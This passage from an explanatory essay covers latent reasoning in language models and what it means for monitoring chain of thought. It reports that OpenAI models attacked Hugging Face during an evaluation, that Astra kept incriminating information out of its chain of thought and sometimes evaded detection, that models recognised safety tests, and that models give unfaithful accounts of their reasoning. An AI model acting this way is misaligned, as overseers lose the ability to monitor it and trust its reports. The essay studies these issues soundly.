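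One token carries little information. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Malik and colleagues converted to ternary weights, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so each token conveys at most about 18 bits. Each of its vectors contains 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, although a model can't make good use of every combination of values.

In latent reasoning, the model uses its final vector from each pass as the next input instead of picking a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, called their version Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, their model runs a set number of these passes, then switches back to words.

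When a model answers a question, it has to run its reasoning steps one at a time, whether they are words or vectors, because each pass needs the result of the one before. During training, a GPU can process all the positions in a written chain of thought at once if the training data contain one. But Coconut's vectors don't exist until the model computes them, so training with six of them takes seven passes in a row.

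### Searching one path or several

A vector can partly make up for this by holding several possibilities at once. Suppose a building has one-way doors from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, E to F, and G to H. We start in room A and want to know which of F and H we can reach.

A model that reasons in words might go from A to B to D, find no way out, and have to go back and try C, E and F. It would need only three moves if it tried C first, but nothing about the doors to B and C shows which is better.

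*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transformer could follow both routes at once. Each room has its own dimension in the vector. To represent several rooms, the model adds their vectors and scales the sum to length 1.

| Step | Rooms in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

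To get from step 1 to step 2, the model compares the vector with the starting room of every door. The doors out of A, B and C each score 0.58, and the doors out of E and G score 0. Attention then adds the rooms that the matching doors lead to. Attention always gives the other doors a little weight, so a filter removes very small values and makes the rest equal. After step 3, the model compares the weight of F, 0.41, with the weight of H, 0, and answers F.

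NETL's markers also spread along every link at once. The comparison with all the doors is a matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve all such problems up to a chosen size. It needs about as many vectors as the graph's diameter, which is the number of doors between the two rooms that are furthest apart. In the best known result for reasoning in words, a transformer writes on the order of n² tokens for n rooms. With 100 rooms and a diameter of 10, the first method takes about 10 vectors and the second takes about 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

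However, nobody has proved that text needs so many steps, and the researchers list this as an open question. Their construction also needs a vector with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. If the vector stored more rooms than it had dimensions, the rooms would interfere with one another, as superposed features do.

Anyone who knew which dimension of these vectors stood for which room could easily list the rooms at each step and trace F back through E and C, but a trained model doesn't come with a key matching dimensions to rooms.

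### What the Coconut experiments found

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, already an old and small model in 2024. They first trained it to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors, starting from the beginning of each chain. They used school maths problems and two sets of logic puzzles. The harder set, ProsQA, gives a list of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories something belongs to, so the model has to search a graph much like the building.

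| Method | School maths | Easier logic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with the vectors left out | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut did much better than written steps on ProsQA and took an average of 14.2 steps instead of 49.4. On maths it took 8.2 steps instead of 25.0 but was less accurate. Producing a vector takes about as much computation as producing a token, since each requires one pass through the network.

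The last two rows make the ProsQA result hard to interpret. A model trained the same way but without vectors scored 95.5%, so most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps. The vectors made a clearer difference in maths, where they raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%. Coconut also needed the written examples to learn from. Without the gradual training, it scored 14.4% in maths, below the model that gave just an answer.

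There is better evidence that the vectors hold several possibilities. Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words early and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, the most probable of four categories after one vector had a probability of 33%. After two vectors, a category on a different branch had a probability of 87%, so the first vector had not settled the model's choice. The model that wrote out its steps reached a dead end in the same puzzle and got past it by using a rule that was not in the puzzle.

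Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on a subset of ProsQA, where guessing would get 50%. The model solved almost every problem with Coconut and about 75% with written steps. A 12-layer model with written steps solved 83%. Their main comparison did not include a model with Coconut's training but no vectors, so it is again unclear where the gain came from.

Each of the trained model's vectors was more similar to the places the model could have reached by that step than to the others. Unlike the construction, the trained model did not weight these places equally. By the fourth step, connections on the correct path received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all reachable connections and 0.12 for unreachable ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces this kind of search, again on graph problems.

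Published experiments on latent reasoning still tend to use small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, on models with up to about 4 billion weights. CODI trains a model so that its vectors at certain steps match those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Loops inside a commercial model

Latent reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a related technique, the looped transformer, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing a token. For example, a 40-layer network that runs ten of its layers four times does as much computation as a 70-layer network but stores only 40 layers of weights.

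Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writes that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. But the loop passes around vectors that nobody can read as text.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Ordinary transformers also do computation between tokens that they don't write out, and looping lets a model do more of it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the details of Astra's design as rumour and questions whether looping hides the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and some of his colleagues said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible.

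Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until models did all their reasoning in vectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on how readable a model's reasoning must be.

### Do the words show the reasoning?

Written reasoning does help people find mistakes. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to add 601 and 106 step by step. It got 717 instead of 707, and a reader can see the mistake in its steps, where it wrote that 601 has one ten. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the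 few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

However, the steps a model writes down may differ from the ones it used to reach its answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful, and Hao and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others that found examples. Claude similarly misdescribed how it added 36 and 59 when it claimed to carry the 1, although it gave that explanation after answering. A written step labels part of a computation, and like the labels in a causal network, it can be clear but wrong.

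The words can also be irrelevant to the answer. Hao and colleagues mention research in which models did better on some problems after producing filler such as "...", because the extra tokens gave them more computation. The filler helped most on problems that split into parallel parts. But when a problem has many steps that depend on one another, a model with too few layers to solve it in one pass has to store intermediate results somewhere. If it can store them only as text, the text is more likely to contain the reasoning. Vectors and loops reduce the need to write intermediate results down.

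According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

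OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But outsiders have less evidence to check such a claim when a model writes less about what it is doing.

These results don't show that loops caused the decrease. The overview doesn't mention loops, and Pachocki said that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, keeping models' reasoning in words won't be enough to keep it readable. OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

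### Translating a vector into digits

One alternative is to translate the vectors into symbols. Dhanraj and Eliasmith did this for arithmetic questions about numbers of up to three digits. They trained a translator to turn a vector from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B into a new vector with a known structure. For the number 842, the structure is

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

Each word and digit here stands for a vector of 2,048 numbers, and ⊛ stands for circular convolution, which binds two vectors into one of the same length. To simplify, suppose each vector has only four numbers. Let "hundreds" be (0, 1, 0, 0) and the digit 8 be (5, 2, 7, 1). Binding them shifts each number in the 8 one place to the right and moves the last one to the front, which gives (1, 5, 2, 7). We recover the 8 by reversing the shift.

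If "tens" moves its digit by two places and "ones" by three, we can add the three results and still look up any digit. Undoing the move for "hundreds" restores the 8 and leaves the other digits scrambled. A program then compares the result with the vectors for all ten digits and picks the closest. The actual vectors start from random numbers, so binding mixes them in a more complicated way and recovery is only approximate.

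The full structure contains the two numbers in the question and the type of problem. Once the program has read these, an ordinary Python function calculates the answer, and a second translator puts the answer back into the model. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the problem types.

| Problem | Model alone | Model writing out its steps | With the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
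| Remainder after division | 53.5% | 69.7% | 98.7% |
| Last three digits of a product | 1.1% | 25.3% | 95.6% |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7% | 1.1% | 99.4% |
| Remainder of a squared number | 7.0% | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| Addition (not in the training data) | 100.0% | 78.8% | 98.2% |

On the eight types of problem used in training, the model averaged 90.4% with the translator, 30.8% with written steps and 17.6% alone. Python did the arithmetic, so this is mainly evidence that the translator read the questions correctly and that the model could use the result. The comparison also disadvantages written steps, because their prompt had no worked examples and the other prompts had two each.

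The translator got each digit wrong in at most about 1.2% of cases. Because the translator is a single matrix, it can rearrange information but not add any, so the model's vector must already have represented the two numbers and the type of problem fairly separately.

This covers very little of what a language model does. The translator reads the question but not the method the model would have used to answer it, and people have to decide in advance what to look for. If a vector doesn't closely match a known type of problem, the system does nothing with it. This happened with every question tested on subjects such as history and philosophy.

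The original translator also depended on questions being worded in a fixed way. In a follow-up, *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (2026), Dhanraj and Eliasmith varied the wording. Accuracy was 53.6% with the single matrix and 93.1% with a small transformer that read the vectors of several tokens. The transformer is harder to inspect than the matrix because it is a neural network.

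### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, an attempt to read vectors without choosing the topic in advance. The lens lists the words that a vector makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations in one layer affect the model's final layer, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 on average, then a value of 2 for that activation in a new text adds about 6 to the lens's score for "spider". The lens adds up these contributions for every token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by score.

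Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the vectors for the "ant" part, the answer changed to 6. Such swaps gave the expected new answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

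These swaps are the kind of evidence McDermott asked for, because they test whether "spider" has the effect its name implies. The lens can also reveal things a model doesn't write. During safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

But the lens misses most of what the vectors contain. The part it can express as a short list of words, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Yet this part matters a great deal for some tasks. In another set of questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping only the J-space part of a concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

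Other tasks hardly use the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's vectors. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the question required the model to state the length or work something out from it.

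Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method. The method has other gaps besides the unexpressed 90%. The basic version only finds concepts that have a single-token name, and the word lists it produces for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. The lists also don't show who did what to whom, the problem that SHRUTI solved with timing.
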